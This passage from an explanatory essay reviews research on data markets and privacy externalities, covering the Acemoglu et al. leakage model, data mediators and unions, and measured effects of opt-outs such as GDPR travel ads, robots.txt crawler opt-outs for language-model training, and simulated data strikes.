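Olga breaks even and the buyer gains 1.31. Pia sells nothing but loses 4.05, because Olga's record reveals 81% of what there is to know about Pia. The total is −2.74, so closing the market would make the three better off overall.

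Acemoglu and colleagues give a general test. Users with v at or below 1 always sell. Closing the market raises total welfare if the first of these sums is larger than the second:

- for each user with v above 1, (v − 1) × what the data of users with v at or below 1 reveals about her
- for each user with v at or below 1, (1 − v) × what everybody's data would reveal about her

Here the first sum is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 and the second is 0.5. Closing a market can help even when the market fails the test. Olga and Pia's market passes only if Pia's v is above 1.62, but closing it helps whenever her v is above 1.5.

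In larger groups, even weak correlations can make the market do more harm than good. In one of the paper's examples, ten people have a v of 0.9 and ten others, who value privacy more, have a v of 5. Records are noisy, and people in the same group have a correlation of 0.05. A correlation of 0.06 between the groups is then enough for the market to do net harm. If users with v above 1 were uncorrelated with everyone else, the market would produce the best possible outcome.

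Closing the market also stops trades that harm nobody. A tax set separately for each person could block only the harmful sales, but the tax authority would need to know how much each person values privacy (v) and how everyone's data are correlated. A uniform tax needs less information but may stop the wrong sales.

Competition between the platforms that buy data doesn't solve the problem either. A second platform can attract users because fewer people like them share data there. Users may then split between two platforms when they would get better service if they were all on one, even if the information they were avoiding would have done more good than harm.

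### Sending data through a mediator

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that users give their data to a trusted mediator instead. The mediator removes whatever a seller's record reveals about people who don't want to sell, and passes on the rest. In the two-person example, it subtracts 0.9 times Pia's value from Olga's. The result is uncorrelated with Pia's characteristic, so the buyer learns nothing about her.

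The paper states that this leaves the information about sellers unchanged, but that is impossible when their data is correlated with a non-seller's. A buyer who knew Olga's characteristic exactly could predict Pia's with an error of only 0.19. To protect Pia completely, the mediator has to cut the information about Olga from 1 to 0.19. With the paper's noisy records, the information about Olga falls from 0.50 to about 0.02.

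When Pia's v is 5, mediation still raises the total from −2.74 to 0.095, because the buyer pays Olga 0.095 for the little it learns about her and gains the same amount. In general, the buyer now has to compensate everyone it learns about, so the total can't be negative and mediation is never worse than closing the market.

But using a mediator can be worse than leaving the market alone, contrary to the paper's theorem. Suppose Olga doesn't mind being known at all and Pia's v is only 1.5. Without a mediator, only Olga sells, and the total is 0.595. If there is a mediator, the buyer does best by buying both records at their full privacy cost, which lowers the total to 0.5.

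The mediator also needs Pia's record to work out what to remove from Olga's, so Pia, who doesn't want anyone to have her data, must give it to a third party to protect it. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails unless people fully trust the mediator. They suggest a simpler version that removes correlations between the averages of different groups, and also mention letting people decide whether firms may use other people's data to target them.

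### When other people's data helps a consumer

Pia gains nothing from the buyer's knowledge. In *The Economics of Social Data*, by contrast, consumers learn from the pooled data too. Each consumer has only a rough idea of what a product is worth to her. An intermediary collects everyone's information, shares it with all consumers and sells it to the producer, which uses it to set prices. Other people's data changes a consumer's payoff by

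½ × (what she learns about her own value) − ⅜ × (what the producer learns about it without her data)

Both amounts are shares of the variance in her value, which is 1. With a fixed price, she buys more when she values the product more, and each unit of knowledge is worth ½ to her. If the producer has the same knowledge, it raises the price by half of any increase in her value, and each unit is worth only ⅛ to her. The ⅜ in the second term is the difference between ½ and ⅛.

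The result depends on why consumers' data is related. Their tastes may be the same, as with a new technology that is equally useful to everyone, though each person judges its usefulness imperfectly. Or their tastes may be independent while their errors are the same, as when patients have different needs for a therapy but all misjudge its risk in the same way. In that second case, the producer learns nothing about a patient from other people's data, but the patient can use it to work out the shared error and correct her own judgement.

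The table gives the effects per consumer when there are very many of them.

| Share of her value she can predict alone | Change in total surplus if everyone shares | Effect of others' data on her: same tastes | Effect of others' data on her: same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.075 | −0.325 | +0.05 |
| 50% | +0.125 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| 10% | +0.325 | +0.075 | +0.45 |

When tastes are the same, the intermediary always makes a profit. The producer pays it 0.25 per consumer, and each consumer sells her data for almost nothing because the others' data have already revealed her value. The trade goes ahead even in the top row, where it lowers total surplus. In the middle row it raises total surplus, but the intermediary's profit is larger than the gain, and consumers lose.

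When errors are the same, consumers don't sell their data. Each consumer holds the missing information that would reveal her value, so she asks for 0.375, but the producer still offers only 0.25. The trade fails even in the bottom row, where consumers would have gained the most. Under the same formula, then, consumers sell too much data in one market and too little in the other.

A larger market makes overselling worse. Suppose consumers have the same tastes and each can predict half the variance in her value. With ten consumers, the intermediary pays them 0.034 in total and collects 2.3 from the producer. With a hundred, it pays them 0.004 in total and collects 24.8, while they lose 12.6 from facing a better-informed producer.

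If people's tastes differ, payments shrink like this only when the data is anonymous. A named record reveals something about its owner that nobody else's data can, so she can refuse to share it unless she is paid enough. The intermediary therefore earns more by collecting anonymous data, even though the producer pays less for it.

### Where too few sales become too many

The accuracy and leakage externalities can be combined for any shared model. If θ_j is how much user j minds an inaccurate model and v_j is how much she minds leaked information, one more sale by somebody else changes her payoff by

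θ_j × (fall in the model's error) − v_j × (rise in leaked information about her)

A buyer and a seller who agree on a price for data ignore how the resulting change in the model's accuracy affects everyone else. They have too little reason to trade when the total effect on others is positive, and too much when it is negative.

The externality can change sign as more users sell their data. In the earlier example of 100 users and an average, each new record improved accuracy less than the one before. Suppose each sale now also costs the other users 3 in total through leakage, or about 0.03 each, while the seller's own privacy cost stays at 1.

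| People who sell | Lowest price that keeps them selling | Effect of the last sale on each other user | Total cost to all users, before payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +1.08 | 1,040 |
| 30 | 0.89 | +0.08 | 453 |
| 50 | 0.96 | +0.01 | 400 |
| 70 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 423 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 500 |

Without payment, only ten people sell their data, but users are best off when 50 do. Each sale up to the 57th helps the other users, and later sales harm them. A buyer who wants an accurate model for its own purposes can easily buy too much data, because raising the price from 0.96 to 0.99 gets all 100 people to sell.

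If leakage also lowered the prices people accept, the buyer could buy data from more than the best number of people for even less money. The balance also depends on whether the buyer uses the model to help users, as a hospital might, or to charge them more, as an insurer might.

### A union that pays or charges its members

Because individual sellers ignore their effect on one another, several economists have proposed that users sell their data together. *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* (Cong and Mayer, 2023) models two platforms that compete for users. Each platform uses the data it collects in the first period to improve its service in the second. Users lose privacy by sharing data, and no single user can affect the outcome.

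If the platforms are about equally good at using data, they collect too little, because a user wants compensation for her loss of privacy and ignores how her data improves the service for everyone else. If one platform is much better at using data, they can collect too much. The stronger platform pulls ahead, which weakens competition and raises prices. This harm comes from market power, since in the model one user's data doesn't leak information about another.

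Cong and Mayer's user union deals with both problems by changing what members gain from sharing, so it doesn't have to negotiate with a platform. It pays members for each unit of data they contribute and funds this with a membership fee that doesn't depend on what they share. To discourage sharing, it charges them per unit instead.

Suppose the platforms are identical, a unit of data improves the service by 1, the privacy cost is 0.1 per unit, and the parameter for the platforms' cost of collecting data is 1. Without a union, the platforms collect 12% of the data they could. The best reward for a union to offer is 1.77 per unit. Members then share data on terms they would otherwise refuse, so it becomes worthwhile for the platforms to collect all of it. Members get their fees back as rewards and gain 0.94 each, more from lower prices in the first period than from better service in the second.

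In another version, the union holds the data and sells it to the platforms, though with these numbers the union would pay the platforms 1.67 per unit to take it. The union also lets each platform buy only as much data as its own users generated, because a platform that could buy its rival's data would have little reason to invest in collecting any.

Such a union can't make its members worse off in the model, because it could always set the reward at zero. This assumes the union knows users' privacy costs and how well each platform uses data. A single reward for both platforms also can't encourage sharing with one and discourage it with the other, although Cong and Mayer suggest separate rewards could.

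The case for discouraging sharing also assumes that the weak platform has much stronger network effects than the strong one, meaning that each new user improves its service for the others by much more. Otherwise, a larger market share for the strong platform would not hurt users. In the paper's numerical examples, the strength of these effects is 15 for the weak platform and 0 for the strong one. When the strong platform has 55% of the market, the weak platform's value would have to be at least 6.9 for an increase in the strong platform's share to hurt users.

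Another difficulty is that users may prefer to stay out of the union and avoid the fee, since everyone benefits from its effect on the platforms. Cong and Mayer find that joining can still be each user's best choice if platforms can tell who is a member and pay non-members less for their data. They also note that some existing data cooperatives are run by a small group of users, and that it isn't clear whether these groups aim to benefit users as a whole.

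### Choosing whose records to sell

*Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) finds that markets can fail even if one person's data reveals nothing about another. In its model, a platform introduces customers to a merchant and decides how much the merchant learns about them. By grouping different customers together, the platform can keep the merchant from charging each one the most she would pay.

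Suppose 100 customers value a product at 1 and 300 value it at 2. If the platform presents equal numbers of both as one group, the merchant charges everyone in that group 1. The high-value customers in the group each save 1. The low-value customers make this price possible but gain nothing from it, because they pay what the product is worth to them.

If customers who keep their data get a benefit of 0.6 elsewhere, and the platform values each unit of customers' savings at 0.5, nobody sells. The platform would pay a low-value customer at most 0.5 for her record, so she refuses. Without her, high-value customers would have to pay 2, so they don't sell either. Yet each pair of customers would create 1.5 in total by selling and give up only 1.2.

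If the benefit elsewhere is 0.4 and the platform values savings at 1, too many people sell. High-value customers keep joining until 250 of them are competing for 100 places at the low price. Each then expects to gain 0.4, the same as elsewhere. The extra 150 add nothing to the group's savings, and each gives up the 0.4 available elsewhere, for a total loss of 60.

Galperti and colleagues offer three remedies:

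- **A data union** collects everyone's records and decides which to sell. In both examples, it would sell 100 of each kind. In the first, the platform would pay it 0.5 per pair, but a low-value member needs 0.6, so the union would have to take the other 0.1 from a high-value member's savings.
- **Data taxes** make sellers allow for their effect on others. A tax of 0.4 on high-value records in the first example, or 0.6 in the second, would support the best outcome, with the revenue going to low-value sellers.
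- **Use-dependent prices** create a separate market for each intended use of a record. A low-value customer could then charge more when the platform wanted her record in order to get others a lower price.

For the union to succeed, members whose records it doesn't sell must keep their benefits elsewhere. Members also can't choose whether it sells their records, which could conflict with the GDPR's right to withdraw consent.

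The taxes vary with the type of record but not with its owner's identity or how the platform uses it. This makes them simpler than Acemoglu and colleagues' personal taxes, but the authority still has to know how each type affects other customers. With use-dependent prices, the market prices reflect those effects, but somebody has to check that the platform uses each record as promised. Galperti and colleagues compare use-dependent prices to the GDPR's requirement that companies specify their purpose when they collect data.

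The paper proves that all three remedies are efficient, but only by its own measure, which excludes the merchant's profit and takes the platform's use of the records it gets as given.

### Who has to belong to the union

A union can prevent leakage only if the people whose data reveals something about its members also belong to it. When v was 3 for both Olga and Pia, a union of the two would have refused to sell. When v is 0.5 for Olga and 5 for Pia, their interests differ. Olga's record is worth 1.81 to the buyer, who could offer her up to that much to leave the union and sell. She would gain up to 1.31, and the union would have to pay her at least that much to stay.

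Pia could afford this, because she would lose 4.05 if Olga sold. But Olga would then earn 1.31 for withholding a record she would otherwise have sold at no gain. The payment would also be wasted if somebody else's record revealed as much about Pia. If ten people each had a correlation of 0.9 with her, paying nine of them to withhold their records would achieve nothing, because the tenth person's record could still reveal 81% of what there is to know about her.

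## Measured effects of opting out

Few researchers have measured the accuracy externality directly, and many of the figures cited for it measure something else. When a person withholds her data, her own loss is the worse service she gets. The marginal loss is how much her withdrawal alone worsens the service for everyone else. The collective loss is how much service worsens for all users when many people withdraw together.

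Suppose all 100 users in the earlier averaging example have sold their data. One withdrawal adds 0.01 to each user's error cost, so the person who withdraws loses 0.01 (the own loss) and the other 99 lose 1.00 in total (the marginal loss). If 50 people withdraw, each user's error cost rises from 1 to 2, a collective loss of 100. That is about twice 50 times the loss from one withdrawal, because each withdrawal raises error more as the pool shrinks. Cui and Cheung's laboratory accuracy curves steepen in the same way.

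When users share the same average, a person who withdraws her data loses no more accuracy than anyone else. A personalised service uses her data both to train the model and to choose what to show her, so she can lose far more than other users if she withholds it.

### What people lose by withholding their own data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how withholding users' data affects those users. Among 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, the researchers stopped the home-page algorithm from using personal data for a randomly chosen group. In that group, the click-through rate on recommended products was 75% lower and the value of purchases was 81% lower, according to a summary of the same title by USC Marshall (2023). Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from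 smaller cities and towns.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates a smaller loss on Netflix. It uses a statistical model of what two million American users chose to watch to predict viewing under other algorithms. Recommending titles at random would reduce viewing by 16%, recommending popular titles to everyone by 12%, and going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier by 4%. These figures cover all viewing, including titles that people search for themselves, which may partly explain why they are so much lower than Alibaba's.

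A user loses 16 points under random recommendations. A list of popular titles, which uses other people's viewing and none of hers, recovers 4 of them. The other 12 depend on both her history and a model trained on other people's, so the 12% is not the value of her data alone. She would lose those 12 points by withholding her data, but she could also lose many of them if everyone else withdrew. Adding the loss from her own withdrawal to the loss from everyone else's can therefore count the same benefit twice.

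Clicks, purchases and viewing are also imperfect measures of what users gain. A shopper who buys less may be no worse off. Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about how much recommendations are worth to viewers. A more recent Netflix field experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), tests improvements to the algorithm rather than the withdrawal of data.

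Experiments like Alibaba's cannot detect harm to other users. If losing some customers' data made the shared model worse, the comparison group would get the worse model too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the damage. Measuring the damage requires training separate models on larger and smaller pools of data.

### What other readers' data adds

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) comes closer to measuring what one user's data does for another. It reports an experiment that ran for more than 20 weeks on a German news site. On each visit to the home page, a reader saw either the editor's order of articles or a version in which an algorithm could choose the fourth article and reorder those below it.

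The algorithm raised clicks on the fourth article by about 4% on average, and by 18.5% for readers who had visited 50 times. When it had little personal data and relied mostly on what other people were reading, it did worse than the editor. The gains from personal data diminished quickly, but the data had to be recent. When a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new personal data for a week, clicks fell below the editor's level.

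On days with more visitors, the algorithm performed better only for readers whose tastes were close to the average. This suggests that an ordinary reader's data benefits other ordinary readers but does little for people with unusual interests. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, though, because the researchers didn't assign the number of visitors at random. Busy days may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as what is in the news.

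### Travel sites before and after the GDPR

The GDPR affected the data of whole websites at once, so it offers a better test of what withdrawals do to a shared model. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, obtained records from a company that serves online travel agencies. The company predicts whether a visitor will buy from the site she is on and, if a purchase looks unlikely, shows her advertisements from rival agencies. It recognises returning visitors by their cookies, small files stored in the browser. A visitor who refuses consent disappears from its records and no longer sees its advertisements.

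The researchers compared two groups of countries from April to July 2018. The law took effect on 25 May in Italy, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, but not in the United States, Canada or Russia, which have similar travel seasons. They estimated the law's effect by subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first. The company trained a separate model for each website, so losing European data couldn't affect its predictions elsewhere.

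The number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5%, although given the standard error, the true drop could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 20%. Recorded searches fell by 10.7%.

The 12.5% figure differs from the share of people who opted out when asked, for two reasons. Some websites hadn't yet complied with the law, so many visitors never got the choice, which lowers the figure. Cookie deletion raises it, because a person who keeps deleting her cookies appears in the records as several visitors, all of whom disappear when she opts out.

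The remaining visitors became easier to track. Before the law, about 6.0% of the cookies seen on European sites in a given week appeared again four weeks later. The law raised this share by half a percentage point, or about 8%.

### How an opt-out can leave cleaner data

Before the GDPR, people who wanted privacy could delete their cookies, browse privately or use a blocker. The company still recorded their visits, but under a new identifier each time, so one person looked like several people who each came once. A person who opts out under the GDPR leaves no records.

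Aridor and colleagues illustrate the difference between blocking cookies and opting out with five people who click on an advertisement, three of whom buy. One of the three uses a cookie blocker, so the advertiser can't link her purchase to her click. The advertiser sees two purchases from five clicks, or 40%, when the true rate is 60%. If she opts out instead, it sees two purchases from four clicks, or 50%, which is correct for the four who remain.

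The same confusion also biases predictions. A person who searches once and then deletes her cookies looks like someone who lost interest, even if she returns the next day and buys a ticket. The model then underestimates the chance that other people who have searched once will buy. The company can't solve this by discarding every record with a single search, because some of those records belong to people who really did search once.

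Cookie deletion is one of the exceptions in which a person's data makes the shared model worse for others. Precision weighting can't fix this, because deleted cookies bias the data in one direction and the buyer doesn't know which records to distrust.

However, this improvement is relative to a person deleting her cookies. If she had instead let the company track her across visits, the model could have learned to tell her apart from other visitors. The study therefore doesn't show that withholding data generally helps the people who share theirs.

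Another possible reason the remaining visitors were easier to follow is that people refuse consent mainly on sites they rarely use, which would leave a larger share of regular customers in the data. The two explanations have different implications for ad prices. Advertisers should pay less to reach a site's regular customers, because a rival agency would find them harder to win over. If cookie deleters have left, advertisers can see more clearly which clicks lead to purchases and may pay more.

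The number of clicks fell by 13.5%, while advertisers' average bid for a click rose by about 12%. Revenue probably fell, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Bids rose gradually, as you would expect if advertisers were learning that clicks led to more purchases than they had thought. Aridor and colleagues find signs of both explanations but more support for the departure of cookie deleters, and they caution that the evidence on bids isn't conclusive.

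### Whether the predictions got worse

The study's two measures of prediction quality moved in different directions. One, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer, rose by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error is about ±2.2 points, so a small decline is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The other measure, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got worse by 0.013, a statistically significant change. The researchers consider this an artefact of a change in who was searching. Most searches don't end in a purchase, so the model usually predicts a low probability and makes its largest errors on people who do buy. After the law, the share of searches by buyers rose by 0.9 percentage points, which raises the average error even if the model predicts each group as well as before.

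The change in the mix of searches can explain only part of the estimated increase in average error. The squared error of a probability lies between 0 and 1, so moving 0.9% of searches from one group to the other can add at most 0.009 to the average. Errors within the two groups didn't rise, so at least 0.004 of the increase remains unexplained, though the estimates are imprecise enough that this gap could be due to chance. The model was also slow to adjust to the new mix of visitors, and the error later began to decline.

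Losing about an eighth of the cookies did not clearly harm this company's ability to tell buyers from non-buyers. This result is the net effect of many withdrawals, combining the damage from having less data with the benefit of having cleaner data, so we can't infer from it what a single withdrawal would do.

It also shows that people who withdraw make those who stay easier to track and possibly easier to predict. Whether that helps or harms those who stay depends on how the sites use the predictions. This leakage effect runs the opposite way from the one in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which people who sell their data expose people who don't.

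### Language models without sites that block crawlers

Website owners can ask automated crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance a language model loses if its developer respects these requests, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. These opt-outs come from publishers rather than individual users. A publisher may control a huge number of pages and may not care how accurate the model is.

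The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked at least one AI crawler on a list as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Each had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from a single test, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, it would be 0.3 points behind. Either way, the difference is too small to mean much.

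Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they blocked crawlers, which cut the text by about another 4%. The average was 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish the same material, and a publisher's opt-out doesn't cover those copies. Removing the sites that opted out reduced the share of documents containing a long passage also found on the *New York Times* site only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

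Every model in this comparison trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so other text replaced whatever the researchers removed. The results therefore measure the effect of losing particular sources when other text is plentiful. A developer that had already used all the text it could find would also have less text to train on.

Specialised knowledge was harder to replace. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without pages from blocked medical sites.

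| Test | Without blocked medical sites | With them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from biomedical research papers | 61.4% | 63.0% | +1.6 points |
| Questions on public health and science | 44.5% | 46.9% | +2.4 points |

Adding news or mathematics pages instead of medical pages changed these scores by at most 0.2 points on the first test and 1.1 on the second, which gives some idea of the random variation. The effect of the medical pages was larger than this, but not by much. In a shorter run with 100 billion tokens, the medical pages made no clear difference. Adding blocked news sites or blocked mathematics and science sites produced no consistent gain in those subjects.

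Respecting the opt-outs also left the model without some facts that few other sites carry. Its score on questions drawn from *New York Times* articles fell from 28.9% to 27.5%.

Fan and colleagues leave open whether the losses would be larger for bigger models or if more publishers opted out. A small model retains few obscure facts anyway, so testing one may not reveal how many are lost when publishers opt out. The study offers only indirect evidence about individual users. If removing more than a thousand news publishers barely changes the general scores, removing one person's posts would almost certainly have no measurable effect on those scores.

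### Simulated data strikes

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) asked how many people would have to delete their data to put pressure on a company. They simulated strikes in which individual users deleted all their ratings from a film recommendation service but kept using it. The service then ranked films for strikers by average rating, while everyone else got personal recommendations from a model trained on the remaining data. The study reported the harm to users who did not strike separately.

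The researchers used two public collections of film ratings, one with 6,040 users and the other with about 138,000. They hid a fifth of the ratings at a time and had the model rank the hidden films for each user. If a user gave five of the hidden films four or more stars, for example, the researchers counted how many of those five were in the model's top five.

In the smaller collection, the full model found 77.4% of the films people liked, only 1.4 percentage points more than a ranking by average rating. A strike by 30% of users lowered the figure to 76.7%, removing half the benefit of personalisation. With 37.5% on strike, the model did no better than a 1999 method with access to all the data. In the larger collection, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit.

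A boycott, in which people stop using the service and also delete their data, does far more damage to the company than deleting data alone. When 30% of users in the smaller collection boycotted the service, the share of liked films it found fell to 53.9%, mostly because it could no longer recommend anything to the people who had left.

### Who bears the loss from a strike

Most of the loss from a data strike falls on the strikers, who give up personal recommendations completely, while other users get only slightly worse ones. The table shows these effects separately for a 30% strike. The last two rows give the harm to non-strikers per striker.

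| | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Share of the benefit lost by each striker | About 100% | About 100% |
| Share of the benefit lost by each non-striker | 25.4% | 4.2% |
| Harm from one striker to one other user | 0.014% of the benefit | 0.0001% |
| Harm from one striker to all non-strikers combined | 0.59 of one person's benefit | 0.10 |

In the smaller collection, each striker loses one person's full benefit and reduces the others' combined benefit by about 0.59 of that amount. In the larger collection, the others' combined loss is only about 0.10. These figures are averages over the whole strike, so the first person to leave probably does less harm than average and the last person more.

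Each striker does less harm in the larger collection because so many people have similar tastes. There, 77% of users would have to strike to hurt non-strikers as much as a 30% strike does in the smaller collection.

Users therefore have much less incentive to free-ride in such a service than in the models based on averages. In the 100-user example, each seller received only 1% of the benefit of her own data. In this service, a user receives about 63% of the benefit of her data in the smaller collection and 91% in the larger one, so she already has a good reason to share it unless her privacy cost is high.

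This depends on the service refusing personal recommendations to people who won't let it train on their data, which it may not have to do. The model that Zielnicki and colleagues built for Netflix learns general rules for turning any viewing history into a set of preferences, so it could apply those rules to someone whose data wasn't used in training. If services allowed this, a person could withhold her data from training and lose almost nothing, and free-riding would be as tempting as it is with an average.

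When one user opts out, each other user loses very little, about a millionth of her benefit in the larger collection. In Han and colleagues' simulations, each user's choice also made very little difference to the others. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) study groups in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, starting from the premise that one person acting alone can't change a system trained on so much data. The total harm can still matter when there are many users, because each of them bears a small part of it.

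### Strikes by people with similar tastes

Vincent and colleagues also simulated strikes in which half of a particular group deleted their data. The other half usually suffered more than users outside the group.

| Half of this group strikes | Fall in liked films found: rest of the group | Fall in liked films found: other users |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.38% | 0.09% |
| Men | 0.71% | 0.64% |
| Users under 18 | 0.27% | 0.03% |
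| Fans of horror films | 0.24% | 0.03% |

Shao and colleagues' concern about users who resemble the people who leave therefore applies to recommendations too. It also fits the German news experiment, in which extra readers helped only those with similar tastes. But when half of the artists went on strike, recommendations for the remaining artists improved slightly. Strikes by groups with more distinctive tastes tended to harm their own members more, though a few extreme groups account for much of that relationship.

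Women who went on a data strike to change a company's policies could do the most damage by recruiting other women, but much of that damage would fall on the women who kept their data in.

### Giving the data to a competitor

Vincent and Hecht (2021) proposed in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* that users put pressure on a company by contributing their data to one of its competitors. Diminishing returns favour this approach because the same records should improve a small competitor's model more than losing them would harm a large company's.

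A better model doesn't necessarily win many customers, though. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used search logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how more data would improve its results. They concluded that sharing Google's search and click records with Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares. Habit also matters, since many Google users in their field experiment didn't switch back after the researchers changed their default search engine to Bing.
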